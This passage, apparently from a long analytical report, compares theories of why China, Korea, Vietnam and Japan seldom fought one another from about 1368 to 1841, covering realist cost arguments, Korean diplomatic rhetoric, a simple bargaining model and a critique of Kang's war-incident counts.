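| With the Jin, 1142 | The Song had lost northern China | Subject | 250,000 bolts of silk, 250,000 taels of silver |
| With the Jin, 1165 | Each side had failed to beat the other | Nephew | 200,000 bolts of silk, 200,000 taels of silver |

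This is good evidence for Wang. The Song had Confucian officials throughout, but its emperor's rank changed with his military position. The payments are a less reliable guide, since the Song paid the Liao large sums even when the two were formally equals.

Kang answered Wang's article in his introduction to the 2013 journal issue where it first appeared. He accepts that Song leaders were pragmatic, but objects that a hierarchy depends on what both parties believe, so Wang can't refute it by studying Chinese attitudes alone. The Liao rejected Chinese civilisation, so Kang would expect them to have trouble agreeing with the Song about status. He contrasts them with the Korean kingdom of Koryo, which admired Chinese civilisation and, he says, sent tribute to the Song but not to the Liao.

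The Koryo example supports Wang's argument. After a Liao invasion in 993, Koryo broke with the Song, adopted the Liao calendar and accepted Liao investiture. It did not resume regular relations with the Song until the 1070s. Koryo's rulers may have admired the Song more, but they deferred to the Liao, whose army could reach them.

The two courts agreed about status in the treaty of 1005 and then kept the peace for 120 years. This fits Kang's general hypothesis that agreement on rank makes relations stable, but it undermines his view that peoples who rejected Chinese culture would struggle to reach such an agreement. Power may decide the ranking, while agreement on it still helps to prevent war.

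### Learning by losing

Wang's theory explains who paid homage to whom, but a Chinese emperor much stronger than his neighbours could still have wanted more than homage. Hui (2017) argues in *East Asia’s Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* that several emperors did want more and regretted acting on it.

The Han dynasty had ruled northern Korea and northern Vietnam around the start of the Common Era, so later emperors could regard both as lost provinces. The Sui invaded Koguryo, a kingdom in northern Korea and Manchuria, between 598 and 614. They requisitioned enormous amounts of grain, labour and animals just as floods and then drought struck northern China, and peasants rebelled. Koguryo surrendered in 614, but by then the Sui dynasty was collapsing. The Tang destroyed Koguryo in 668 with the help of Silla, a kingdom in southern Korea that supplied soldiers and a base close to the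 fighting. Silla then took the territory while Tibetans and Turks kept the Tang busy elsewhere.

Vietnam was no easier to conquer. The Song invaded in 981 and 1077, failed both times, and agreed on a border in 1078. Hui repeats figures of 500,000 men for the Mongol invasion of 1284 and 300,000 for that of 1287, though both are probably too high. The Vietnamese beat both armies, then promptly sent a tribute mission to end the war.

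The Ming failure had a more lasting effect. China had previously lost Vietnam only when it was weak, so a later dynasty could reasonably hope to get it back. The Ming lost it at the height of their power and, as Hui notes, no longer thought of it as a province to recover. She quotes the political scientist Alex Vuving, who called peace between the two countries "the institutionalization of the memories of war".

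She also answers Kang's challenge to find Chinese officials who argued that conquest was futile. The Ming founder warned his descendants not to repeat the Mongols' overreach, and the emperor who withdrew from Vietnam cited precedents showing that Vietnam had been a liability under the Han. That emperor had a defeat to justify and would have looked for respectable precedents in any case, but the court clearly accepted the burden of conquest as a respectable reason.

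Hui, drawing on Wang's book, disputes Kang's view that the Ming could have kept Korea after the war with Hideyoshi. The war cost the Ming treasury more than 7.8 million taels of silver, about two years of national income. Ming military strength had been declining since the Mongols won a major battle in 1449, and Wang puts its lowest point between 1549 and 1644, which includes the whole war.

Korea's later history fits the argument less well. The Ming never invaded Choson, so they had no failure there to learn from. The Manchus did invade, and in 1637 they forced the king to surrender within weeks, then left him on his throne. Emperors might still have remembered the fate of the Sui, but that was a thousand years old by 1637. A better explanation, which Hui also offers, is that Chinese rulers nearly always needed their armies for dealing with northern neighbours first. The Manchus also had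 a more pressing use for their armies in 1637, since they had not yet conquered China.

### Distance, size and good government

The realist Robert Gilpin argued that each further expansion costs an empire more and brings in less, until the empire stops growing. Michael Swaine and Ashley Tellis, whom Hui quotes, think that China's limits often lay where soldiers and officials cost more than local taxes brought in.

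Distance added to that expense. An army in Vietnam had to bring supplies through difficult country, and Le Loi's guerrillas won partly by cutting its supply lines. But the Qing conquered Xinjiang in the eighteenth century, even though it is much farther from Beijing than Seoul is. They did so partly because the Zunghar Mongols, who held much of Xinjiang, were a threatening military rival, and Choson was not.

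The gap in size also discouraged small states from attacking China, since they would almost certainly lose. In 1388 the Ming demanded territory in northern Korea, and Koryo's government sent an army to fight for it. The commander, Yi Songgye, declared that fighting the Ming was futile, turned his army round and overthrew the government. He later founded Choson as King Taejo. His son King T'aejong told officials to serve the Ming with integrity, but also to strengthen fortifications and store supplies. Hui reports that T'aejong complained of having to "endure" the Ming and restrain his anger. His preparations show that he had not fully accepted the hierarchy, though he may have accepted it enough to keep sending gifts.

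Hui's most original point is that the Confucian institutions Korea and Vietnam borrowed from China made both countries harder to conquer. Kang treats the borrowing as a sign of shared values, but a Chinese-style bureaucracy was also good at collecting taxes, raising troops and putting them under one command. It also helped Vietnam conquer Champa. The countries that adopted Chinese institutions were largely the same ones that could mobilise a national army, so the peace among them doesn't show whether shared values or military strength mattered.

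### A simple model

The cost argument is easier to judge if we write it down. Suppose the strong side compares two options, ruling its neighbour directly and accepting its deference. Call the value of direct rule *V*, the cost of conquest *C* and the cost of occupation *O*. Let *F* be what the strong side gets from a deferential neighbour, including prestige, trade and a quiet border, after paying for gifts and banquets. The strong side annexes its neighbour only if

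*V* − *C* − *O* > *F*.

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They are not estimates for any real dynasty.

| Case | *V* | *C* | *O* | Net gain from annexing | *F* | Strong side's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 25 | Accept deference |
| Direct rule is worth more | 120 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 25 | Annex |
| Conquest is cheaper | 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 25 | Annex |
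| Occupation is cheaper | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 25 | Annex |
| Deference is worth less | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 5 | Annex |

Each change has a plausible historical counterpart. Silla made conquest easier for the Tang by supplying their armies near the front. The Ming made Yunnan, in the south-west, easier to hold by moving in Chinese settlers. An emperor whose subjects stopped caring about foreign envoys would gain less from deference. The Manchu victory of 1637 shows why conquest and occupation need separate terms, because a country that is easy to defeat can still be hard to govern.

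The weak side makes its own comparison. Deference costs it *D*, in gifts, humiliation and lost freedom. If it resists, it faces a probability *q* of attack. An attack does damage *W* whoever wins, and with probability *p* the weak side loses and forfeits its self-rule, worth *S*. It submits only if

*D* < *q* × (*W* + *p* × *S*).

Again, these numbers are only illustrative.

| Case | *D* | *q* | *W* | *p* | *S* | Expected loss from resisting | Weak side's choice |
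|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Submit |
| Deference costs more | 35 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Resist |
| Attack is less likely | 20 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 | 100 | 18 | Resist |
| War does less damage | 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 100 | 17.5 | Resist |
| Defeat is less likely | 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.05 | 100 | 17.5 | Resist |
| There is less self-rule to lose | 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.3 | 30 | 19.5 | Resist |

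Deference protects the weak side only under certain conditions. Suppose a defiant neighbour is worth −5 to the strong side, because it raids the border and embarrasses the emperor. At the starting values, annexation yields 10, which is better than defiance but worse than deference (25), so the weak side can avoid an invasion by submitting. If the net gain from annexation rises to 30, the strong side invades whether or not its neighbour submits. If occupation costs 70 instead of 50, annexation yields −10 and the strong side won't invade even a defiant neighbour. Deference may then still bring trade or recognition, but it isn't needed to prevent an invasion.

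Zhou Fangyin, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has made a related argument using game theory. As The National Interest's *China Is Capitalizing on the West's Mayhem* summarizes it, China chooses between conciliation and a punitive expedition, and its neighbour chooses between armed opposition and nominal submission. They reach a Nash equilibrium in which China is conciliatory and neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

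In *‘Tributary’ from a Multilateral and Multilayered Perspective*, the historian Song Nianshen finds Zhou's two-player model too narrow because it leaves out domestic politics and other powers. Most of the objections also apply to the simpler version above. The Qianlong emperor, for example, responded to trouble on the Burmese border far more aggressively than his predecessors had. His father had replaced local chieftains there with regular officials, so the trouble now affected territory that the court governed directly. This administrative reform within China changed the emperor's reasons for fighting without any shift in the balance between China and Burma.

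We also can't use the model to decide whether Kang or the realists are right, because most of Kang's theory fits its two inequalities. An emperor who needs loyal tributaries to look legitimate has a high *F*. A Korean king who sincerely believes in the hierarchy has a low *D*, since kneeling to a rightful superior doesn't humiliate him. The exception is Kang's suggestion that emperors often never made the calculation.

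### Can realists be wrong?

Kang's main complaint about realism is that it can explain any outcome. If a strong state conquers a weak one, realists say that the strong exploit the weak, and if the weak state arms or finds allies, they call it the balance of power. Kang adds that when states fail to balance, realists invent new kinds of balancing, such as "soft balancing", "underbalancing" and even "prebalancing". Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist, rejected simple tests of the theory and predicted only that balances would form eventually. The historian Paul Schroeder, whom Kang quotes, concluded that realists had made their theory immune to historical evidence and, in doing so, made it useless for explaining history.

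This is fair criticism of realism as a whole, but it applies less to Wang, whose claim could have been proved wrong. The Song could have refused to call the Liao emperor an equal, or the Jin could have submitted to the Song out of respect for Chinese civilisation, but neither happened.

The cost argument is more vulnerable to circular reasoning, because anyone who infers from peace that conquest must have been too expensive has assumed the answer. Historians need separate evidence of the costs, such as grain supplies, troop numbers, treasury balances and rebellions elsewhere. Wang collects this kind of evidence for the Ming, which makes his case for that dynasty stronger than general remarks about distance. Kang's side has the same problem, because it is just as easy to infer from a war that the parties must have disagreed about rank.

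Kang also objects that China's dominance can't explain both the peace in the east and the constant war in the north. This objection works against a realist who looks only at the distribution of power, but not against the cost argument, because the terms of the bargain were different in the north. Steppe peoples could raid China and ride away, and they had few towns or tax registers for a conqueror to take over. Relations improved when the terms did. Song credits border trade with easing the long conflict between the Ming and the Mongols, and the Mongols did not have to adopt Confucianism first.

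### Telling cost from consent

For most of the period, Korea and Vietnam were both deferential and expensive to conquer, so their peace with China fits either theory. The timing of Chinese threats is more informative. If cost held emperors back, they should have pressed a neighbour hardest when the treasury was full, the northern frontier was quiet and that neighbour was divided. If they were following an accepted hierarchy, they should have applied pressure after offences against it, such as a usurpation or a missed mission, even when the moment was inconvenient.

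In Vietnam, breaches of the tributary rules often coincided with conditions that made conquest look easier. The Ming invasion of 1406 and the Qing intervention of 1788 both followed usurpations, which broke the rules. But a usurpation also divides a country and produces exiles who promise an invader local support.

Korea offers a cleaner comparison. Yi Songgye took the throne from a dynasty that the Ming had recognised, and in 1455 a Choson prince, later King Sejo, took it from his young nephew. Each usurper kept control of the country and its army. The Ming didn't invade either time. They refused Yi Songgye the royal seal for the rest of his reign, and recognised Sejo within a year or so. Two usurpations can't settle the question, and the Ming had other concerns in both periods. But the cases suggest that breaking the rules was enough to cause diplomatic trouble, while the Ming would invade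 only if the country also looked easy to take.

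## The case that the weaker side used deference as a tool

King Sejo used his dealings with the Ming to help him seize the throne. As king, he used Ming envoys and rhetoric for his own purposes, some of which conflicted with Ming authority. Huh (2024), in *Joseon*, takes the example from *Boundless Winds of Empire* (2023) by Sixiang Wang, a UCLA historian (not the realist Yuan-kang Wang).

Kang and the realists mostly try to explain why emperors held back. Sixiang Wang thinks Korean diplomats persuaded them to. The political scientists Ji-Young Lee and Brantly Womack also focus on the weaker side. Lee thinks its rulers deferred mainly to beat rivals at home, while Womack thinks they deferred in exchange for recognition of their autonomy.

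### Telling an emperor how to behave

In Wang's account, tribute did not guarantee Choson's safety. Its relations with the first Ming emperor were volatile, and the Ming conquered Vietnam despite its history of tribute. Choson responded by repeatedly describing the Ming as a moral empire in memorials, poems and ceremonies, hoping that Ming officials would feel they had to live up to that description.

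In a review of *Boundless Winds of Empire*, Kuhn (2023) explains that Wang finds two kinds of rhetoric in these texts. In the "autoethnographic" kind, Koreans portrayed themselves in terms the Ming already valued, such as a "country of propriety and righteousness". In the "imperializing" kind, they urged the Ming to act on its professed values. Together, they made Korea look deserving of good treatment and the Ming obliged to provide it. In a passage that ChinaTalk quotes, Wang concludes that envoys wanted to convince emperors that "behaving according to Korean expectations was the best way to be imperial."

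In legend, Kija, a Chinese sage of the eleventh century BC, brought civilisation to Korea, which would make Korean culture nearly as old and respectable as China's. Choson officials looked for evidence of his arrival and found none. According to Huh's summary of the book, they then produced some, including relics in Pyongyang for Ming envoys to admire on their way to Seoul.

*Chosŏn's Office of Interpreters* (Sixiang Wang, 2020) describes how interpreters reconciled talk of fealty with bribery, extortion and deceit. Chosŏn's founder needed interpreters he could trust, because some of those he inherited were still loyal to the old dynasty and had begged the Ming emperor to overthrow him. In 1394 he put Sol Changsu, who came from an elite Uighur family, in charge of training new ones. Sol proposed recruiting clever commoner boys under fifteen. Students who still couldn't understand Chinese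 or Mongolian after three years went into the army.

Choson eventually knew far more about the Ming than the Ming knew about Choson. Its envoys used family connections at the imperial court and learned to deal with the rivalries between Ming agencies. Their moral appeals were presumably more effective when they knew which official to approach.

### An embassy to Khubilai in 1260

Choson's diplomats learned much of their method from how the previous dynasty, Koryo, had handled the Mongols. *Transition under Ambiguity* (Li 2020) reconstructs one of Koryo's embassies in unusual detail, partly from a letter by Kim Ku, a Korean minister.

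The Koryo court fled to the island of Kanghwa in 1232, and the Mongols kept demanding that it return to the mainland. In 1259 the crown prince set out to submit in person to Möngke, the Mongol ruler. Möngke died before the prince reached him, and two of Möngke's brothers began fighting over the succession. The prince went to one of them, Khubilai.

While the prince was travelling through northern China, a local governor invited him to bathe in a hot spring at an old Tang palace. He declined, because an emperor had bathed there and he was only the prince of a vassal state. People admired him for knowing the rites. Several of the many Confucian scholars on Khubilai's staff took up the Korean cause. When news came that the prince's father had died, they persuaded Khubilai to send him home as king.

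The new king had apparently promised to leave the island, but he was in no hurry to do so. In June 1260 he sent an embassy to congratulate Khubilai on taking the throne, though its real purpose was to get more time. The envoys carried a petition to Khubilai, along with Kim Ku's letter to a "Scholar Zhang", probably Zhang Yi, one of Khubilai's senior ministers.

Kim's request was practical. He wrote that the Koreans had started rebuilding their old capital, but that after nearly thirty years it was full of trees and weeds. He worried about what Mongol inspectors would report. He offered Zhang the precedent of Shusun Tong, the Confucian who designed the court ceremonies of the first Han emperor in 200 BC. The comparison flattered Zhang, but it also cast Khubilai as the founder of a great Chinese dynasty who still had to earn that reputation.

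The embassy returned in September with a delay and several other concessions. Khubilai's edict let the Koreans keep their own style of dress and decide when to return to their capital. He promised to withdraw his troops by the following autumn, recalled his resident overseers and forbade anyone but himself to send envoys. Nine days later, the Mongol general who had been threatening the king left Korea.

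Khubilai was still at war with his brother, so he had good reason to want a quiet Korea, apart from anything the Koreans said. His advisers knew this. Zhao Liangbi, one of the Confucians, had recommended sending the prince home with honours as a way "to acquire a state without using any soldiers." The Koreans' moral appeal seems to have won over the ministers, who then gave Khubilai a practical reason to agree, which was that it would save him soldiers.

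Choson's later successes were mostly smaller. In 1429 King Sejong asked to stop paying tribute in gold and silver. *Items of Tributary Gifts (Pangmul 方物) Sent to the Ming Dynasty* (Koo 2021) shows that Choson sent local specialities instead. Choson also persuaded the Ming to let it resume buying water buffalo horn, which had military uses, and to lift a rule that had confined its envoys to their lodgings in Beijing.

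In the oddest case, the Ming statutes recorded that Choson's founder had murdered four Koryo kings and was the son of a man who had in fact been his political enemy. Eiji Kuwano calls this the biggest issue in Choson's diplomacy with the Ming before 1592. In a second article, *Diplomatic Negotiations with Ming Dynasty during the Reign of King Seonjo*, he follows the embassies of 1573, 1574 and 1575 that finally secured a correction. An interpreter, Hong Sunon, gathered much of the information the embassies needed.

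These minor cases are better evidence for Wang than the famous case of the Ming army fighting the Japanese in Korea. Wang argues that two centuries of Korean appeals had given Ming officials a sense of responsibility for Korea, though he accepts that strategy mattered too. Kuhn finds this persuasive. But the Ming had an obvious strategic reason to fight Hideyoshi in Korea, since he was on his way to China, and no such reason to care who a dead king's father was. Correcting the record required little of them, though, so Wang's best evidence shows only that rhetoric could win small concessions.

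### Using the emperor against rivals at home

Ji-Young Lee's book *China's Hegemony* explains deference through domestic politics. A ruler with a weak claim to his throne can use the emperor's recognition against rivals who lack it. Lee therefore expects rulers to comply when investiture strengthens them at home and to resist when it doesn't.

Korea's early dealings with the Ming are hard to explain unless its rulers used deference as a tool. According to Hui's summary of Lee's findings, Korea complied in 1370, defied the Ming in 1388, complied again in 1392 and defied them again in 1398. The same Ming emperor reigned for nearly all of that time, and Korean culture can't have changed much either, but Korea's government did. In 1392 Yi Songgye had just seized the throne and badly needed legitimacy.

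Even a ruler who complied could do so grudgingly. When a Ming envoy came to install a stone marking Korea's subordinate status, King Kongmin of Koryo avoided him and later threw the stone away. In 1370 Kongmin agreed to become a tributary, but he also sent an army into disputed territory despite a Ming warning. *The Aggressive National Defense Posture* reports similar behavior by the early Choson kings, who seem to have paid tribute to protect their regimes while looking for chances to expand.

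The Vietnamese factions whose claims Chinese officials debated wanted the same thing, and Kang told ChinaTalk that a favourable answer often helped them at home. In Japan, deference could hurt a ruler at home. The shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu signed himself "subject, the king of Japan" to restore a lucrative trade with the Ming, and generations of the Japanese elite denounced him for it.

Lee's theory explains the timing of deference well, but not why a Korean nobleman should have cared what the emperor thought of his king. Investiture helped a king against rivals only if people in Korea respected it, so even a cynical king needed some subjects who sincerely did. It also wasn't indispensable, since Choson's founder managed without it.

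### Womack's exchange

Brantly Womack, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *China and Vietnam: The Politics of Asymmetry* (2006) that weaker and stronger countries trade deference for recognition. The weaker country wants the stronger one to recognise its autonomy, and the stronger one wants to know that the weaker one accepts the difference in power and won't challenge it. The weaker country can defer and still refuse particular demands, as long as it doesn't dispute who is stronger.

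Womack thinks such pairs are prone to misunderstanding because the relationship matters so much more to one of them. A Chinese emperor had many neighbours and rarely thought about Vietnam. His officials dealt with it piecemeal, often without knowing much about it. The Vietnamese court had one enormous neighbour and watched it constantly, so it could easily mistake a series of unrelated Chinese decisions for a plan. If the Vietnamese then armed or stalled, the Chinese would see disloyalty and press harder, which would confirm Vietnamese fears and could lead to a war neither court wanted.

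The theory adds a condition to the cost argument. The cost of a war can deter a ruler only if he has a fair idea of that cost and of what his neighbour intends. Envoys carried news that helped him judge both, and regular missions gave officials a routine for settling small disputes before their rulers got involved.

But the stronger side has to want to exchange self-rule for deference. Hui quotes Womack's own judgement that after Vietnam became independent, China "continued to harbor a sense of entitlement" to it. Vietnam sent tribute throughout the following centuries, but China dropped the claim only after the Ming occupation failed, so Vietnam got its recognition by winning a war. Deference afterwards let the Ming accept the result without admitting defeat.

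### King abroad, emperor at home

Vietnam's rulers were kings to the Chinese and emperors to their own subjects, an arrangement whose name Huh translates as "feudal exterior/imperial interior". It was a serious breach of the rules, which allowed only one emperor under Heaven. It was also convenient, because the Chinese court received the submission it expected and the Vietnamese ruler didn't have to look like a subordinate in his own capital.

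The Chinese court certainly knew some of the time that Vietnamese rulers called themselves emperors. When the Ming invaded in 1406, they published a list of the Vietnamese usurpers' crimes that included taking imperial titles. Later courts received Vietnamese exiles and sent envoys to Hanoi, so they very likely heard the word "emperor" too.

Chinese rulers may have put up with this partly because they didn't expect foreigners to follow all their rules. In March 1428, just after Ming forces left Vietnam, the emperor heard that Mu-bang, a chieftaincy on his south-western frontier, had delivered its annual silver late. According to the record translated in NUS's *Xuan-de*, he refused to punish the messengers, saying that such peoples "need not be subject to China's laws", and told his officials to reward them.

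The Chinese court also had a practical reason to ignore the rival emperor in Hanoi. An emperor who officially noticed him would have to act, and the Ming had already tried that. An official who raised the subject would give his superiors a problem they had no good way to solve, as the man who complained about Vietnam's false reports in 1482 found out.

So the double title was safe only as long as the emperor chose to ignore it. In 1406 he wanted to invade, and he used the title as a reason for war. Vietnam's rulers relied on Chinese indifference, which they could encourage with polite letters but not control.

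### Did they mean it?

Liam Kelley, a historian of Vietnam, thinks many Vietnamese envoys accepted their country's lower place in a civilised world with China at its centre. His *Beyond the Bronze Pillars* (2005) examines the poems they wrote on the road to Beijing. Kelley finds pride in the poems at belonging to that world, rather than the resentment modern nationalists expect.

Poems by envoys are hard to use as evidence, because envoys were selected for their mastery of the Chinese classics and often wrote for Chinese hosts. An envoy who hated the Qing would be unlikely to say so in a poem for those hosts. Kelley's reading may still be right about the envoys, but they were the Vietnamese most likely to feel that way.

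Hui reviews much of the same scholarship and sees the deference as more performance than belief. She compares Chinese writing to English today, which people use all over the world without submitting to the United States. She also distinguishes Chinese civilisation from the Chinese state. Educated Vietnamese could love the classics while loathing the government in Beijing, and she thinks many did. Her argument explains much of Kelley's evidence, but not the poems in which envoys seem content with Vietnam's rank as well as its culture.

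A better test is what tributaries did when no Chinese official was watching. Vietnam's rulers called themselves emperors, while Choson's didn't. Huh, who admires Wang's book but thinks it makes the Koreans too calculating, relies on the historian Choe Jongseok to explain Choson's behaviour. Choson abolished the sacrifice to Heaven at the round altar, a rite that belonged to emperors. Its officials performed a ceremony of homage facing the distant Ming palace. When they wrote the history of Koryo, they put its kings in the section for noble families, where a Chinese historian would have put a vassal. Choe argues that they did this mainly because they believed in a universal civilisation and wanted to play their proper part in it, and that Ming pressure mattered little.

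This is strong evidence against a purely strategic reading of early Choson, but it doesn't refute Wang, who accepts that Confucian ideals mattered to Korean diplomats. People often argue most effectively for things they believe, and a Korean who sincerely thought the Ming ought to be a moral empire had good reason to tell them so when he wanted the silver tribute reduced. Fear also contributed to Choson's deference. Hui cites evidence that Choson formally adopted its policy of "serving the great" on hearing that the Ming had invaded Vietnam.

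Belief and practice are easier to tell apart after the change of dynasty in 1644. Koreans regarded the Manchus as barbarians with no right to lead the civilised world, and many Vietnamese agreed. Both countries still sent tribute to the Qing and accepted investiture from them for more than two centuries. The arrangement therefore worked without sincere respect, though such respect may have made deference easier for Choson under the Ming.

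### Rulers who didn't care

The weaker side's sincerity may matter less than the stronger side's conscience, because shame won't make a ruler behave well if he doesn't mind being called bad.

Koryo made two similar pleas to the Mongols within about eighteen months, with different results. In the winter before the crown prince's journey, a small Korean mission told Möngke that the court would gladly leave its island but was afraid of the Mongol troops, "like a mouse in the hole watched by a cat outside." Möngke asked why the Koreans should fear his soldiers if they were really on his side, and offered only to order the troops not to intrude. In 1260, Khubilai granted nearly everything in the second plea.

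Besides the change of ruler, Koryo's crown prince had by then submitted in person, and Khubilai had a civil war to win. But Li makes a good case that Khubilai's ministers mattered too. Khubilai did not need to care about Confucian opinion himself, as long as he listened to ministers who did. They wrote the edicts, refuted accusations that the Koreans were cheating, and the following year negotiated with Korean envoys by passing notes in written Chinese, which both sides could read.

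The Ming sent both eunuchs and scholars to Korea as envoys. Before 1450 most were eunuchs, whom Seo Yunhee, in an essay for Smarthistory, describes as aloof and sometimes tyrannical. That year the Ming sent Ni Qian, a respected scholar, and the delighted Koreans assembled their best poets to meet him. Choson published the verses that such visitors exchanged with their hosts, and often made the visitors sound more virtuous than they had been. Huh reports that this became a convention and helped keep envoys in check. The Koreans had much less influence over eunuchs, who answered mainly to the emperor, than over scholars, whose careers depended on their reputation among the people who would read those books.

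Koryo persuaded the ministers, who wrote of it as a *fan*, a self-governing vassal that stood like a fence around the empire. But Li finds that Khubilai still thought of Koryo in the Mongol way, as a country that had surrendered. Khubilai later made it join his two invasions of Japan.

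## Whether there was less war, and whether hierarchy explains it

All three explanations assume that China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan seldom fought one another. In *The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of his 2010 book, Kang wrote that the four states fought only two wars among themselves from 1368 to 1841: the Ming invasion of Vietnam and the Japanese invasion of Korea. He and several co-authors have since counted the violent incidents in Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese records.

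The counts are good evidence that these states fought each other less than European states did, though how much less depends on what one counts. They provide very little evidence about why these states fought less.

### The Chinese and Korean records

For the 2010 book, Kang drew about 800 incidents from a chronology of Chinese wars by the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences. He then added a similar work by South Korea's Institute of Military History. *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (Kang, Shaw and Fu 2016) describes the combined dataset as more than 1,100 entries on war and other violence.

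Kang (2014), in *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?*, broke the Chinese entries down by opponent.

| Incidents in the Chinese source | Ming | Qing, to 1841 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting with Central Asian peoples | 192 | 52 | 244 |
| Fighting with Korea, Japan or Vietnam | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Pirate raids | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Diplomatic, or not involving China | 13 | 5 | 18 |
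| Rebellions and other internal conflict | 287 | 177 | 464 |
| Total | 578 | 235 | 813 |

Kang's article gives 547 and 260 as the totals for the two dynasties. This report instead uses the sums of his rows, which agree with his percentages and grand total.

About 74% of China's 331 violent encounters with outsiders were with Central Asian peoples, and only 8% were with the other three states. This fits the contrast Kang draws between the eastern states and the northern frontier.

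The Korean source has 327 incidents between 1392 and 1841. Of these, 175 belong to interstate wars, 110 are pirate raids, 35 are border skirmishes and 7 are rebellions.

An incident is much smaller than a war, and Kang warns readers not to confuse the two. Some entries in the Chinese source don't involve force. The number of entries also depends on how much detail the compilers recorded. The Imjin War takes up 100 entries in the Korean source, while the Chinese source has only 26 for all of China's fighting with Korea, Japan and Vietnam over nearly five centuries. So we can cautiously compare categories within one source, but comparing totals between the two sources would be meaningless.

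### The Vietnamese chronicle

For Vietnam, Kang and colleagues used a court chronicle that Nguyen dynasty scholars compiled from Vietnamese and Chinese texts and published in 1884. They recorded the violence it describes from 1365 to 1789, when the chronicle ends. According to Kang's project web page, *Early Modern East Asian Dataset*, the three sources together come to about 1,400 entries.

Each participant has a two-digit code. The first digit gives the type of group and the second gives its country. The Ming government is 31 (a state in China), the Later Le government is 33 (a state in Vietnam), and Vietnamese rebels are 43. Other researchers can use the codes to find, for example, every clash between the Chinese and Vietnamese states.

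It was harder to tell a war from a skirmish. The Correlates of War project, the standard dataset on modern wars, requires at least 1,000 battle deaths, but the Vietnamese chronicle doesn't give casualties for each incident. Kang and colleagues therefore judged each entry from its description. They called it an interstate war if one side was attempting conquest or had mobilised on a large scale, and a border skirmish if the fighting arose from local conditions and had neither feature. They counted the Ming capture of Dong Do, now Hanoi, in 1406 as a war and a raid from Champa in 1444 as a skirmish.

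They admit that the line is not always obvious. For example, they count the Le government's attempt in 1701 to fortify the border against a Qing nobleman's incursion as a skirmish, though it is unclear whether anyone fought.

| Type of conflict in Vietnam, 1365–1789 | Incidents | Share of incidents | Years in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate war | 69 | 24.7% | 39 |
| Border skirmish | 18 | 6.5% | 15 |
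| Internal revolt | 100 | 35.8% | 56 |
| Struggle for the throne | 89 | 31.9% | 64 |
| No Vietnamese dynasty involved | 3 | 1.1% | 3 |
| Total | 279 | 100% | |

External conflicts made up 31.2% of the incidents, and nearly all the rest were revolts or struggles for the throne. Vietnam had an interstate war in 39 of the 424 years, or 9.2%. Most of the interstate war entries come from the Ming occupation.

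The article's introduction gives 27 years and 7% instead, and Kang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The table is more likely to be right, because 39 years is 9.2% of the 424-year period. Twenty-seven years is only 6.4%, and comes to 7% only if one rounds the period down to 400 years. If the table is right, the introduction's figure leaves out nearly a third of the war years.

Kang and colleagues conclude that China did not figure prominently in Vietnam's security concerns, noting that it makes up only 8.4% of the participants in the chronicle's conflicts. But this percentage is misleading, because nearly half of the 560 participants are the Vietnamese state itself, and most of the others are Vietnamese rebels, factions and rival dynasties. Even if much of the fighting was part of one occupation, China was the foreign state that appeared most often, with 47 of the 83 foreign appearances.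 Champa had 30 and Laos had 6.

The large share of internal violence doesn't show that Vietnam felt safe from China either. By that reasoning, Choson, the most dutiful tributary, would have had far more to fear from its neighbours than Vietnam did, because rebellions are only about 2% of incidents in the Korean source. A simpler explanation is that Vietnam was harder to govern. The compilers may also have had different interests, since the Korean work is called *Wars of the Korean People* and probably favours fights with foreigners.

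### Two wars or eight

Kang lists six major wars in East Asia between 1368 and 1841, but counts only the first two as wars among the four states.

| War | Dates in Kang's list | Why Kang leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese invasion of Vietnam | 1407–1428 | Counted |
| Japanese invasion of Korea | 1592–1598 | Counted |
| Manchu conquest of China | 1618–1644 | Manchus are nomads |
| Manchu invasions of Korea | 1627, 1637 | Manchus are nomads |
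| Chinese conquest of Xinjiang and Tibet | 1690–1757 | The opponents are nomads |
| Opium War | 1839–1841 | Britain is not an East Asian state |

Hui noticed that Kang changes how he classifies the Manchus partway down the list. He counts them as nomads when they invade Korea and conquer China, but calls their later conquest of Xinjiang Chinese. This lets him count their peaceful relations with Korea from 1644 as evidence for his theory without counting their invasions of Korea a few years earlier as evidence against it.

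Kang doesn't apply this rule consistently in his tables. The 175 incidents of interstate war in the Korean source include 75 from the Manchu invasions. If the Manchus count as nomads, the total should be 100.

Hui also objects that the list omits the Qing campaign in Vietnam of 1788–1789. Both sides were among Kang's core states by then. His Chinese table records no fighting between the Qing and any other East Asian state, but he and his co-authors later coded the campaign as an interstate war in the Vietnamese data.

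The size of the campaign is uncertain because the Chinese and Vietnamese records disagree. Hui reports Kang's account of both in a 2017 conference paper. In the Chinese records, the Qing sent 8,000 men and about 5,000 came back. In the Vietnamese records, they sent 200,000. Even on the Chinese figures, about 3,000 men did not return, which would probably meet the modern threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. That would make three wars by Kang's own rules, and Hui agrees that three wars in 474 years is still very peaceful.

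The next table shows how the total changes as the rules are relaxed. It uses Kang's dates, treats the two invasions of Korea as separate wars and counts every calendar year in which a war was under way. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Wars included | Number of wars | Years with war | Share of 1368–1841 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang's two | 2 | 29 | 6.1% |
| Add the Qing campaign in Vietnam | 3 | 31 | 6.5% |
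| Add the Manchu invasions of Korea | 5 | 33 | 7.0% |
| Add the Manchu conquest of China | 6 | 58 | 12.2% |
| Add the conquest of Xinjiang and Tibet | 7 | 126 | 26.6% |
| Add the Opium War | 8 | 129 | 27.2% |

The later rows exaggerate the fighting, since the Qing did not campaign in Central Asia every year from 1690 to 1757. The first three rows still support Kang's claim that China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan were mostly at peace, even though Hui's corrections more than double the number of wars.

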